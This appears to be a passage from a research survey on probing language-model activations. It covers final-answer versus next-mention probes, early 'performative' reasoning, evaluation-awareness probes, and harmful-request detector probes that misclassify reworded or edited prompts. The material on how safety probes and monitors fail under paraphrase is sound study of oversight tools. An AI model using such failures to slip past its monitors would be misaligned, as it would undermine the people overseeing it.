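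A weak final-answer signal may well be present in both sets, so the first row does not show that the final answer is unreadable. The probe scores 3.5 points above chance in that row, which is 1.7 standard errors, short of the 3 that the researchers had required in advance. In the second row it scores 4.5 points above chance, which is enough to pass with 883 positions instead of 353.

The researchers also tracked how well a probe could read the final answer as the conclusion approached. Accuracy was 18.2%, which is chance, sixteen tokens before the conclusion first names the answer, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before. It then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. A stored decision would presumably stay readable once the model had written it down, although by then the model can also retrieve the answer from its own text. The rise and fall fits better with a signal for producing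 the next word than with a stored decision. A study that reported only the peak would make a probe that mostly detects the next word look like one that reads the final answer.

The same thing can happen with evaluative judgements. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studies language models that judge evidence and must fill in a reasoning field before a verdict field. It concludes that the verdict token only repeats what the model has already committed to in its written reasoning, so the probabilities at that token cannot show how the model decided.

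The method would need to change for yes-or-no verdicts. With only two candidates, a next mention that differs from the final answer reveals that answer, since it must be the other candidate. In the formula, 1/(K − 1) is then 1, and the next-mention probe cannot beat chance. A researcher studying "acceptable" and "unacceptable" would have to include, for each verdict, equal numbers of positions before the eventual verdict and before its opposite, so that knowing the next word doesn't help predict the verdict.

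### Could the probe have found the answer?

The probe's accuracy on final answers might be low because it is too insensitive to detect them. Researchers can check for this by planting a known signal and testing whether the probe finds it. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026), one method of comparing probes never reported a signal where there was none, but it also missed a weak artificial signal in all 20 trials in both settings.

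Han and colleagues added the right candidate's vector to each activation and retrained the final-answer probe. On Qwen's DecisionDepth activations, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth, and 24.9% at a thirtieth. Its accuracy on the unaltered activations was 22.1%, lower than with the weakest planted signal. In Llama, accuracy on the unaltered activations was 24.0%, between the results for a thirtieth (21.7%) and a tenth (28.9%). On BIG-Bench Hard, the probe recovered the full-strength signal but scored 17.7% at a tenth, close to the chance level of 17.3%. Its failure to find the final answer there is therefore much weaker evidence that the answer is absent, since it would have missed a moderately weak signal too.

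These comparisons hold only for a final answer encoded the same way as the planted one. The model could represent its conclusion along another direction, or in a form that no linear score can read, as in the earlier example where the answer depends on whether two numbers match. A test can also miss a weak signal. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) planted a signal in its own negative test and found that detection became reliable only at about 7.7 times the level measured in the real data, so it makes no claim about weaker signals.

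Another possible explanation is that the probe was too simple. The researchers trained four probes of increasing size, the largest with 6.3 million weights, to predict the final answer from activations recorded before any reasoning. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 30.0% to 95.9%. On new puzzles it stayed between 15.7% and 19.3% for every probe at every stage of training, where chance is 17.6%. The larger probes had memorised their training data, much as Hewitt and Liang's did with random tags. But this test used activations from before the reasoning, so it doesn't show how a larger probe would do at the positions in the table.

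Planted signals are also useful for deciding which negative results to discard. The researchers looked for an early answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, using the activation at the end of the prompt. Their first probe could not recover a planted answer, so they discarded its result. A redesigned probe recovered answers planted at a tenth of full strength 88.2% of the time, but it identified the model's real answer 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

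### Answers that are readable from the start

That last result seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater* (2026), in which Boppana, Ma and colleagues could often read the answer to an MMLU question before the reasoning began. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Their attention probe learns which tokens matter and takes a weighted average of the activations at all tokens so far, whereas an ordinary linear probe uses the activations at one token. They trained it on reasoning cut off at random points so that it could predict the letter of the final answer from any amount of text.

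On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers, the best attention probe averaged 88.0% across all positions, while the best linear probe averaged 31.9%. An attention probe trained on random labels got 28.2%, about the same as guessing, so flexibility alone does not explain the attention probe's success. Someone who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the answer was not present.

Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the answer. They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, and they had a second language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read the reasoning so far and identify which answer it pointed to, if any. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the second model matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together.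 The researchers call the MMLU reasoning "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing as if undecided when its activations already strongly indicate an answer.

An upcoming mention of the answer is unlikely to explain the earliest of these results, because the attention probes beat chance while the model was still processing the question and was not about to write an option. Han and colleagues add that in this kind of task the model rarely writes the answer letter before its conclusion. An upcoming mention is harder to rule out later in the reasoning, because *Reasoning Theater* has no probe for which option the model mentions next.

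But even a confident early reading can be overturned. One MMLU question asks what a line of Python 3 code prints. The probe rated option B, which would be right in Python 2, most likely, and its confidence rose to 90% as DeepSeek-R1 went through the options. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe began at 90% confidence or more and never dropped below that. We can't tell from this count how often a confident start holds, because it leaves out responses where confidence started high and later fell. In the 215 responses, the model reconsidered, backtracked or announced a new insight about half as often per step as in the others.

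In practice, the early reading is often good enough. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, the model kept 97% of its MMLU accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. But overall accuracy can stay level while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) instead cuts off the reasoning at successive steps to find where the answer stops changing.

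The difficulty of the question matters more than the exam it comes from. A probe on the smallest model in the DeepSeek-R1 family, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance on the same MMLU questions and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The researchers interpret this to mean that large models recall the answers to these questions, while small ones have to work them out.

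In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for early answers across 12 tasks and found a short horizon on those that need step-by-step work. Their probe, Tele-Lens, passes an activation through a small trained network and then the model's own output layer to produce a prediction over words. They applied it to Qwen3-32B and to a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on these tasks, which should make its reasoning as decisive as possible.

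In the parity task, the model has to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe's results at successive points in the counting were:

| Model | Two digits still to count | One digit still to count | All digits counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained on the tasks | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

Guessing gives 0.5, so the answer becomes readable only when the counting is finished. At that point the model is also about to write "even" or "odd". Xu and colleagues trained probes for upcoming words, but did not choose positions where the next candidate and the final answer differ. The late jump could therefore come from reading the answer, the next word or both.

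Tele-Lens found an early signal on MMLU and on commonsense questions, in line with *Reasoning Theater*. Xu and colleagues regard it as a rough impression of the answer. On almost all tasks, the answer the probe read from the first few tokens was correct less often than the answer the model gave when told to skip its reasoning. If the model had already worked through the problem internally, one would expect the early reading to be more accurate. However, a better probe might close the gap.

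They also show how a probe can appear to detect planning when it has found something simpler. Early activations predicted the total length of the reasoning well in the parity task, where the reasoning grows with the number of digits in the prompt. The prediction was much worse in a task about finding paths between points, where the length depends on the path and isn't evident from the prompt.

A probe can also predict later tokens when the model has not prepared for them. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes between pre-caching, where a model computes features that don't help with the next token because they will help with a later one, and "breadcrumbs", where the features that help with the next token also happen to help with later ones. Its experiments favoured breadcrumbs in small models like GPT-2, but pre-caching became more important in larger models.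 *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that pre-cached features in Gemma 2 contributed less to predicting later tokens than features the model had learned for predicting the next one.

### The opposite result on MMLU

Han and colleagues also ran their two-target comparison with the attention probe from *Reasoning Theater*, and the result reversed. They let Qwen3-8B reason at length about MMLU questions and tested the probes on 467 questions. This time they used every position where the model went on to mention an option letter other than its final answer within the next 64 tokens. They had fixed the rules for this run before generating the data, though two earlier attempts with other models had failed their validity checks.

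The probes could read both targets, but they read the final answer much better. At layer 22, the final-answer probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 62.8 points, and the next-mention probe beat it by 23.0. At layer 31, the margins were 57.6 and 17.3 points.

The next mention is harder to predict because it changes during a response while the final answer stays the same, and this accounts for some of the difference. Even the best single-letter guess for each question would match the next mention only 57.7% of the time. When the researchers divided each probe's gain by the largest gain possible, the final-answer probe still scored higher, at 0.87 versus 0.32.

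Several further checks that the researchers added after seeing the result suggest that the probe tracks the model's eventual answer. The probe's accuracy was still 40.2 points above the baseline at positions before the reasoning had referred to any option, so it can't have been copying a letter from the reasoning there. Repeating the most recently mentioned letter would have gained only 17.5 points overall. The text does seem to help, because on questions with positions both before and after the first mention of the final answer, accuracy rose from 73.1% before the mention to 90.0% after it.

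The most informative check uses the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong. On these, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. A model might represent the correct answer but write a different one, and a probe that detected correctness would then fail to predict the written answer. These results are good evidence that the probe reads the model's own answer, but not that the model causally uses what the probe reads or has committed to that answer.

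No one knows why the order reversed. DecisionDepth and this experiment differed in the model, the task, the kind of probe, the choice of positions, the prompt, the definition of the next mention and the use of the model's extended reasoning mode. Han and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task by running Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both tasks under the MMLU procedure. On DecisionDepth, the next-mention probes did not train reliably for either model. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 probes reduced their error even on the training data. Han and colleagues reported no accuracies for that task because a probe that hasn't learned anything can't show that information is missing.

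On MMLU, the results for Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer, by 35.6 points at layer 19. Results for the same model strongly favoured the next mention on DecisionDepth, so the order may reverse without a change of model. The MMLU result is exploratory because the researchers wrote new rules for it after a training check had failed. At a deeper layer, the average is unreliable because one of the three main final-answer probes did not train properly.

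I suspect the task first, though only in a loose sense, because MMLU questions can often be answered from recall, whereas a DecisionDepth answer has to be worked out.

### Changing the next mention

Han and colleagues also tried to intervene on DecisionDepth. They first steered Qwen3.5-4B's layer-20 activations in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for a chosen candidate. To check that the method worked, they applied it where the model writes its final answer, which a working intervention should be able to change. It changed none of 400 answers. They declared the experiment uninterpretable, since an intervention that fails even there cannot show whether the model uses the signal elsewhere.

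Interventions on readable information fail often enough to justify this check. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, decoded the carried digits in addition problems from Olmo-3-7B's activations. But in 64 attempts, replacing activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the answer that the swapped carry implied. Dalton notes that the model may store carries in a more complicated form, or that the intervention may have been in the wrong place.

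Han and colleagues then replaced the whole layer-20 activation at a point where the model was about to name candidate B. They took the replacement from another point in the same reasoning, where the model was about to name candidate C.

| Inserted activation | Model names C next | Model names B next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| From before a mention of C | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| From a random position | 8.6% | 52.4% |
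| From before another mention of B | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Random noise of matched size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

The controls show that the effect depends on which candidate the inserted activation was about to produce. Disturbance alone has almost no effect, and using a random position usually does not produce C. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of the swapped runs, compared with 0.3% without any intervention, a difference of about one answer in 397 runs.

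This is the most direct evidence that the next mention can change without changing the final answer, but it is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The swap was exploratory, and the researchers had not decided beforehand how small a change in the final answer would count as no effect. The swap was also almost certain to change the next word, because the full activation just before a name contains whatever the later layers need to produce it. And since the puzzle remains in the prompt, the model could name the wrong candidate and then use the puzzle to reach the right answer.

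## Counterfactual prompts and paraphrases

A probe that predicts the final answer rather than the next word may still be relying on the prompt's phrasing. Researchers can test this with two kinds of edit. A content edit changes what the model has to judge while keeping the wording as close as possible, so the probe's score and the model's answer should both change. Neither should change under a paraphrase, which rewords the prompt but keeps its content.

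Either edit alone leaves a loophole. Changing "How do I forge a prescription?" to "How do I renew a prescription?" keeps the topic, the length and the form of the question. If the probe's score drops, the probe was not reading only those. But the edit also removed the word "forge", and a probe that detects that word would drop too. A paraphrase can remove the word and keep the request. If the score stays high, the probe doesn't need the word, though it might still be reading the topic, which the paraphrase left in place. Four prompts cover both loopholes:

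| | With "forge" | Without "forge" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | How do I forge a prescription? | How do I fake a doctor's note for pills? |
| Harmless | How do I forge a horseshoe? | How do I renew a prescription? |

A probe for harm separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, while a probe for the word "forge" separates prompts by whether they contain it. A researcher who tests only "forge a prescription" against "renew a prescription" cannot tell which kind of probe they have, because the two prompts differ in both harm and wording.

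### Probes that read the phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, made both edits to test probes that detect harmful requests. They trained each probe on last-layer activations at the end of the prompt, using one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new requests from the same collections.

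The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe for harm should call the new requests harmless, but these probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them, depending on the model and the datasets. Finally, GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests so that they no longer resembled the harmful ones they came from. These are the results for AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions:

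| Model | Harmful request | Harmless content, same phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

Each figure is the share of requests that the probe classified correctly. The content edit mostly didn't change the probe's classifications, though it should have, and the paraphrase made a large difference when it should have made none.

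The probes also missed harmful requests with unfamiliar phrasing. When Wang and colleagues trained them on one harmful collection and tested them on two others, the best of 28 results was 43%, and one probe on Gemma-3-27B detected none of the harmful requests in one test set. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

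The models could apparently distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. When the researchers asked three of them directly whether a request was harmful, they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each dataset tested, though the test included only the original requests, not the edited ones. The problem more likely lies in the probes' training data. The harmful examples were in one style and the harmless ones in another, so a probe could succeed by learning the style.

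A researcher can remove that shortcut by training on all four combinations of content and style. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) does this for probes that predict whether a prompt is a test or comes from an ordinary user. Test prompts are often multiple-choice questions, while user prompts are mostly conversational. Devbunova therefore had a language model rewrite user questions in a benchmark's layout, and took conversational test prompts from a dialogue dataset. The probes use Llama-3.1-8B's activations at layer 24.

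| Prompts | Called a test after the usual training | Called a test after training on all four kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Conversational user questions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User questions in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

After the usual training, which used only benchmark questions and conversational user questions, the probe sorted prompts almost entirely by layout. It still classified nearly all the user questions as user questions when they were rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout. The retrained probe no longer depends on layout, but it may not detect whether a prompt is a test. Both kinds of user question came from one collection of chatbot conversations and the test prompts came from other collections, so a probe could also classify the prompts correctly by their source.

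*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids the layout problem by building its direction from 16 matched pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same style, length and topic, but one suggests a test and the other suggests real use. Such pairs still need paraphrases, because if the test versions openly mention a benchmark, a detector for words like "benchmark" could tell the two versions apart just as well.

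When a probe fails on a paraphrase, the cause may lie in the probe or in the model. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fitted an honesty direction to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The direction's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions and between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded ones. Swapping individual words lowered the AUROC as much as restructuring the sentence. The model might still separate honest from dishonest answers to the reworded questions along another direction, or it might no longer separate them clearly.

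In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true and false statements, scrambled their word order and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained a new probe on each altered version, which would have found the truth signal if it had only moved to a new direction. Instead, true and false statements became harder to separate as their wording became less probable under the model. This happened in all four model families, and also on a subset of exam questions that the model answered correctly under normal conditions.

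The probes' decline need not count against them. Haller and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each statement was true, and Llama-3.1-8B's answers deteriorated faster than the probes as the wording became less natural. The model may have become less sure what was true, in which case a good probe of its judgement should weaken too.

Some signals are less sensitive to rewording. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that a signal for correct answers in Qwen2-7B lost only 7.2% of its performance across five phrasings, but the new phrasings just added openings like "To be precise". *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) found that rewording a query had little effect on probes on Llama-3.1 but substantially affected those on Gemma-2, especially in the early layers. Robustness to rewording in one model is therefore weak evidence of robustness in another.

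### Separating the verdict from what usually comes with it

A single edit may not be enough if two properties tend to occur together. If most questions that cite a rule have the verdict "unacceptable", a probe trained on moral verdicts may learn to detect rules instead. *Rule vs. Consequence* prevents this by balancing its questions. Half cite a rule or norm, half ask about outcomes, and each half has equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable acts. The training set has 180 examples of each of the four combinations, and the main test set has 60 of each.

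With this balance, knowing a question's style does not help predict the verdict. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores along the style direction correlated with style at 0.90 and with the verdict at 0.03. Scores along the verdict direction correlated with the verdict at 0.86 and with style at 0.02. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave similar results. The verdict direction therefore does more than detect rules.

New phrasings reduced accuracy much more for the style direction. Its probe classified every question in the main test set correctly, but only 19 of 32 (59%) handwritten questions that avoided the original templates. That is about one standard error above guessing, and a keyword search got 75%. In one of the four sources, both kinds of question begin with the same words, and a probe trained on the other three sources scored 52% there. The style probe therefore probably learned, in large part, the opening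 words of the questions.

The direction still has some effect on the model's answers. The study includes ten pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair share a scenario, such as a doctor with two patients and one dose of a drug, where the rule and the outcome favour opposite verdicts. Pushing activations along the style direction raised accuracy on the rule questions from 4 to 7 out of 10 and changed none of the answers to the ten outcome questions. These samples are very small. The wider steering results are hard to interpret because two of the paper's tables give average shifts of opposite sign (+2.03 and −1.08) for what appears to be the same push on the same kind of question.

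A simpler design keeps the topic fixed and reverses the evaluation. For *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) wrote 100 sets of three prompts. In one set, the positive prompt is "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", the negative prompt replaces "accepted into" with "rejected from", and the neutral prompt is about receiving an email. Venkatesh scored each prompt by comparing the model's next-word probabilities for words like "congratulations" with those for words like "sorry" and "noted". A set counts as a flip if the positive prompt scores higher than the neutral one and the negative prompt scores lower.

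The flip rate was 69% in Llama-3.2-1B, 80% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 85% in Qwen2.5-3B. Venkatesh compares these rates with a chance level of 50%, which is too high. A model that responded only to the topic would shift the same way for good and bad news, so it would never flip. If each shift went up or down at random, a quarter of the sets would flip. The evidence against topic detection is therefore stronger than Venkatesh claims.

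However, the flip rate adds little to two simpler numbers. In Llama-3.2-1B, good news moved the score in the right direction 79% of the time, and bad news did so 88% of the time. At least 79 + 88 − 100 = 67% of the sets therefore had to flip. If the two kinds of error were independent, the rate would be 0.79 × 0.88, or about 70%.

The flip test also doesn't show where in the model the evaluation happens. To investigate this, Venkatesh patched activations from the good-news or bad-news run into the neutral one. The effect of good news usually peaked 53% to 66% of the way through the layers, and that of bad news at 14% to 27%. Venkatesh suggests that bad news may peak earlier because words like "rejected" are easier to detect from the surface of the text. The flip test cannot exclude this explanation, because replacing "accepted" with "rejected" changes both the word and the news. A paraphrase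 like "The programme turned me down" would help to separate the effect of the word from that of the news.

A verdict can also be confused with the word that expresses it. If every question has the form "Is this acceptable?", a signal for approval will look identical to a signal for the word "yes". Likewise, steering that makes the model write "yes" more often will look like steering towards approval. Researchers can separate the two by also asking the opposite question, "Is this unacceptable?", so that approval is expressed by "no".

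Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, used this control for a direction in Qwen3-8B that is supposed to track whether the model is on course to succeed. They derived the direction from 300 scripted games in which a player edits paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, subtracting the average activation just before the text satisfies the rule from the average just after. They then had the model attempt 455 competition maths problems and asked, "Do you think your answer is correct?" The activation on the reply was higher along the direction for "yes" than for "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, it was higher for "no".

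They found the same reversal when they steered. They gave the model 400 partial solutions and asked whether each would lead to the right answer, with ten repetitions:

| | Asked if the answer is correct | Asked if the answer is incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected if the push raises confidence | More "yes" | Less "yes" |
| Expected if the push favours the word "yes" | More "yes" | More "yes" |
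| Result | More "yes" | Less "yes" |

The inverted question rules out a preference for "yes", but a direction that represents anything positive would give the same result, because "correct" is a more positive word than "incorrect". Two other results make that explanation less likely. Pushing along the direction also made the model less likely to backtrack in its reasoning, which involved no yes-or-no question. When Jiang and colleagues steered the tokens of one option in a list, the model did not choose that option more often. However, a related direction, built to contrast text before and after the player first receives positive feedback, raised the option's share of choices from 37.7% to 44.1%.

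The signal's average over the last ten tokens before the answer also distinguished problems on which the model usually expressed confidence from the others, with an AUROC above 0.75. The direction therefore doesn't only reflect the word "yes" in the model's reply.

### When a paraphrase changes the answer

A paraphrase should leave the answer unchanged, but moral verdicts can depend on how the story is told. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) applied 11 kinds of edit to 2,939 accounts of everyday conflicts and asked four models who was at fault. Overall, 12.4% of verdicts changed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found more stability in a different task, where models choose what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Over 262 reworded prompts, none of four models showed a reliable shift in how often it put the subject,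 such as the dog, first, though individual answers may still have changed in both directions.

Those individual changes are the most informative cases for a probe, because the answer changes while the content stays the same. The probe's prediction should change too if it reads the answer, and stay the same if it reads the content.

Suppose a researcher writes 100 moral questions in five wordings each, making 500 prompts. The model gives the same answer to all five wordings of 80 questions. For the other 20, it gives one answer to three wordings and the opposite answer to two. One probe uses only the content of the question and always predicts the model's more common answer to it. A second probe tracks the model's actual answer to each prompt but is wrong on 8% of prompts of every kind.

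| Probe | Right on 80 stable questions (400 prompts) | Right on the common answer to the other 20 (60 prompts) | Right on the less common answer (40 prompts) | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the content | 400 | 60 | 0 | 92% |
| Follows the answer | 368 | 55 | 37 | 92% |

The probes have the same overall accuracy, but the one that reads content is wrong whenever the model departs from its usual answer. If the answer changed in only one wording out of five, the content probe's accuracy would rise to 96%, and it would look better than the probe that follows the answer.

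Researchers can fix this by scoring the probe within each question, as with the harmful and harmless groups earlier. For each of the 20 questions, they can pair every wording that received one answer with every wording that received the other, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs per question. The content probe assigns the same score to both prompts in a pair, so its AUROC over all 120 pairs is 0.5, while the answer-following probe will have a much higher AUROC.

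The 120 pairs come from only 20 questions, so they provide less evidence than 120 independent pairs would. If a probe follows the change in 15 of the 20 questions, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 53% to 89%. If the model samples its answers at random, the researcher also needs to run each wording several times, because otherwise random variation can look like an effect of the wording.

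A probe that tracks the model's answer may only be detecting the wording that changed it. Suppose "walked out of the wedding" makes the model more likely to answer "unacceptable" than "left the wedding early" does. A probe that had learned to detect "walked out" would then track the answer too. To guard against this, researchers can use different rewordings in training and testing, and check whether a classifier given only the words tracks the change in answer equally well.

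If the probe's score follows the content of a prompt while the model's answer changes with the wording, the score cannot fully explain the answer. For example, if removing the word "forge" stops the model from refusing but the probe's harm score stays high, the word must have contributed to the refusal in a way that the score does not capture. The harm signal might still be one of several factors, but it was not enough to produce a refusal without the word.

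*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found both patterns in a counting task. Llama-3.2-3B had to count repeated tokens, and the correct answer was 10. The researchers worded the instruction in five ways and used the model's own output layer to see which number its residual stream favoured before layer 26:

| Wording | Number favoured before layer 26 | Model's answer |
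| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |
| "List first" | 8 | 8 |
| "Simple" | 8 | 8 |

The internal number matches the answer in three of five wordings. With the original wording, the correct count is present before layer 26, but the model writes 14. This result comes from one model and a small set of wordings, on a task that involves no judgement of good or bad, but it shows that the same internal reading can come before different answers.

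*Rule vs. Consequence* reports figures that allow a similar comparison for moral verdicts. The verdict probe was trained to predict the benchmarks' labels, not the model's answers. On the 240 main test questions, it predicted every label correctly, whereas Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the labels only 61% of the time. The probe's predictions would therefore have matched the model's answers on about 147 questions and differed from them on the other 93.

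The gap was widest for acceptable acts in questions about outcomes. The probe classified all 60 as acceptable, but the model's answers matched on only 11. The direction may predict well how the benchmarks' annotators judged each act, or some feature of the text that correlates with their judgements, but it predicts the model's own verdict poorly. On MMLU, by contrast, Han and colleagues' probe usually matched the model's own answer even when that answer was wrong.

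### Edits that change too much

Both tests depend on changing one thing and keeping the rest constant. This is difficult with ordinary language because changing the content can also change the tone, the length or how natural the sentence sounds.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* reports an edit to accounts of conflicts that originally ended by asking whether the narrator was in the wrong. The edit replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". The researchers expected this to make the models more lenient, but in three of the four models, verdicts moved from blaming no one to blaming the narrator. The facts of the conflict were the same, but the new ending made the narrator sound less willing to accept criticism. A reasonable judge might count that as evidence, in which case the edit changed the content.

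Automated rewriting can introduce other differences. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose harmless replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, which can produce odd requests like "How to make a bread". Some of the probes' false alarms may be reactions to this odd wording. When Devbunova had user questions rewritten as benchmark questions, some of the rewrites had answers filled in. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers and 94% to 95% afterwards, so the answers had been hiding part of the effect.

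Even handwritten pairs can differ in more than the intended feature. One example in *Negative Before Positive* compares bad news about regaining weight with a neutral sentence about a hiking trail, so the two differ in topic as well as in whether they are bad news.

Researchers can limit these problems by measuring the effect of wording separately and then averaging over it. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, made small, morally relevant changes to dilemmas in which the model must decide whether to break a rule. For example, they replaced a stranger with a member of the family. They asked each question in three forms, with the two possible actions in both orders and ten repetitions, giving 3 × 2 × 10 = 60 answers per version. The effect of an edit v on a dilemma x is

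shift = P(break the rule | v(x)) − P(break the rule | x)

where each probability is an average over the 60 answers. Most average shifts across 22 models were between 5 and 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people also found significant shifts for all three kinds of edit, which suggests that the edits changed something people consider morally relevant. A study of an internal signal could average the probe's score over the same 60 versions, and then check whether an edit that shifts the answer more also shifts the score more.

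A paraphrase can also change the meaning. "Left the wedding early" and "walked out of the wedding" describe the same departure, but the second suggests a protest. If both the probe's score and the answer change, the model may have responded correctly to a new meaning. Having people judge whether the two versions mean the same thing, without seeing the model's answers, reduces this risk. It would be a mistake to discard paraphrases because they change the model's answer, since they provide the cases where the content stays the same but the answer differs.

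Interventions need the same checks as probes, since a component can affect the outcome under one wording and not another. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) repeated its ablations after replacing the places and objects in a task where the model must produce the right name out of two. The model still solved the task, and the average effect of removing individual features was similar. But removing some features had a larger effect with the new words, and removing others had a smaller one.

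A signal can pass all of these tests and still have no effect on the answer. In the two-number model, the unused s would pass them because every prompt that sets e also sets s to the same value.

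## When the outcome stops changing

A model's answer may change as it reasons, so even a probe that tracks the model's own answer doesn't show that the answer is settled. Researchers can measure how settled it is at a given point without reading or changing the activations. They cut the reasoning at that point, have the model continue from there many times, and count how often the outcome differs. The continuations vary because the model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities.

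Suppose a model has written a third of its reasoning about whether it was acceptable to leave a friend's wedding early. If 20 continuations from that point all end in "acceptable", the verdict is nearly settled. If 12 end in "acceptable" and 8 in "unacceptable", the verdict still depends on what the model writes next.

In a free continuation, the model finishes its reasoning before it answers. Researchers can also force an immediate answer by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning. The two methods can give different results. A model might answer "acceptable" every time it is stopped at the one-third mark, yet end with "unacceptable" in 40% of runs when it can continue reasoning from there. Free continuations measure commitment directly, while forced answers show which way the model leans when its reasoning is cut off.

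### Measuring disagreement between continuations

If q is the share of continuations from one cut-off piece of reasoning that end in refusal, their disagreement is

continuation variance = 4q(1 − q)

This variance is 0 when all the continuations agree and 1 when they split evenly. If seven out of eight refuse, q = 7/8 and the variance is 4 × 7/8 × 1/8 = 0.4375, so a single exception takes it almost halfway to its maximum.

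| Split of eight continuations | 4q(1 − q) | Chance of this split with a fair coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 to 0 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 7 to 1 | 0.4375 | 6.2% |
| 6 to 2 | 0.75 | 21.9% |
| 5 to 3 | 0.9375 | 43.8% |
| 4 to 4 | 1 | 27.3% |

If each outcome were a coin flip, weighting each value by its probability would give an expected score of 0.875. This is below 1 because eight flips usually split unevenly. For a true refusal rate p and N continuations, the expected score is (1 − 1/N) × 4p(1 − p).

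Eight continuations are too few to show that any one outcome is settled. If one continuation in ten would end differently, all eight still agree 43% of the time. Averages over many prompts are more reliable, but they can hide differences between cuts. An average of 0.2 could mean that about 6% of continuations from every cut end differently, or that 23% of the cuts are coin flips and the rest are unanimous.

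Low variance after a cut also doesn't show whether the prompt or the reasoning settled the outcome. Suppose a researcher samples eight pieces of reasoning for each of two prompts. For the first prompt, all eight always lead to refusal. For the second, four always lead to refusal and four always lead to an answer. The continuation variance is zero for both prompts, although the reasoning makes all the difference for the second. A standard identity separates the two cases:

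4Q(1 − Q) = average of 4q(1 − q) + 4 × variance of q

Here Q is the refusal rate over all runs from the prompt, and q is the refusal rate for each piece of reasoning. The left side is 0 for the first prompt and 1 for the second. A researcher therefore needs to know both how much outcomes vary given the prompt alone and how much they vary after the cut.

### Refusals that are predictable from the first token

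In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) combined an early probe with resampling. They studied four open models that reason before answering: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. For the probe, they used 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which resemble harmful requests. Each model responded once to each prompt, and a response counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers labelled it as one.

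The probe is a logistic regression on the final-layer activation at the first token of the reasoning. When the researchers scored it separately on harmful and harmless prompts, its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95 and its balanced accuracy was between 76% and 88%. The probe therefore detects more than whether a request is harmful. Probes at earlier positions were weak through most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end.

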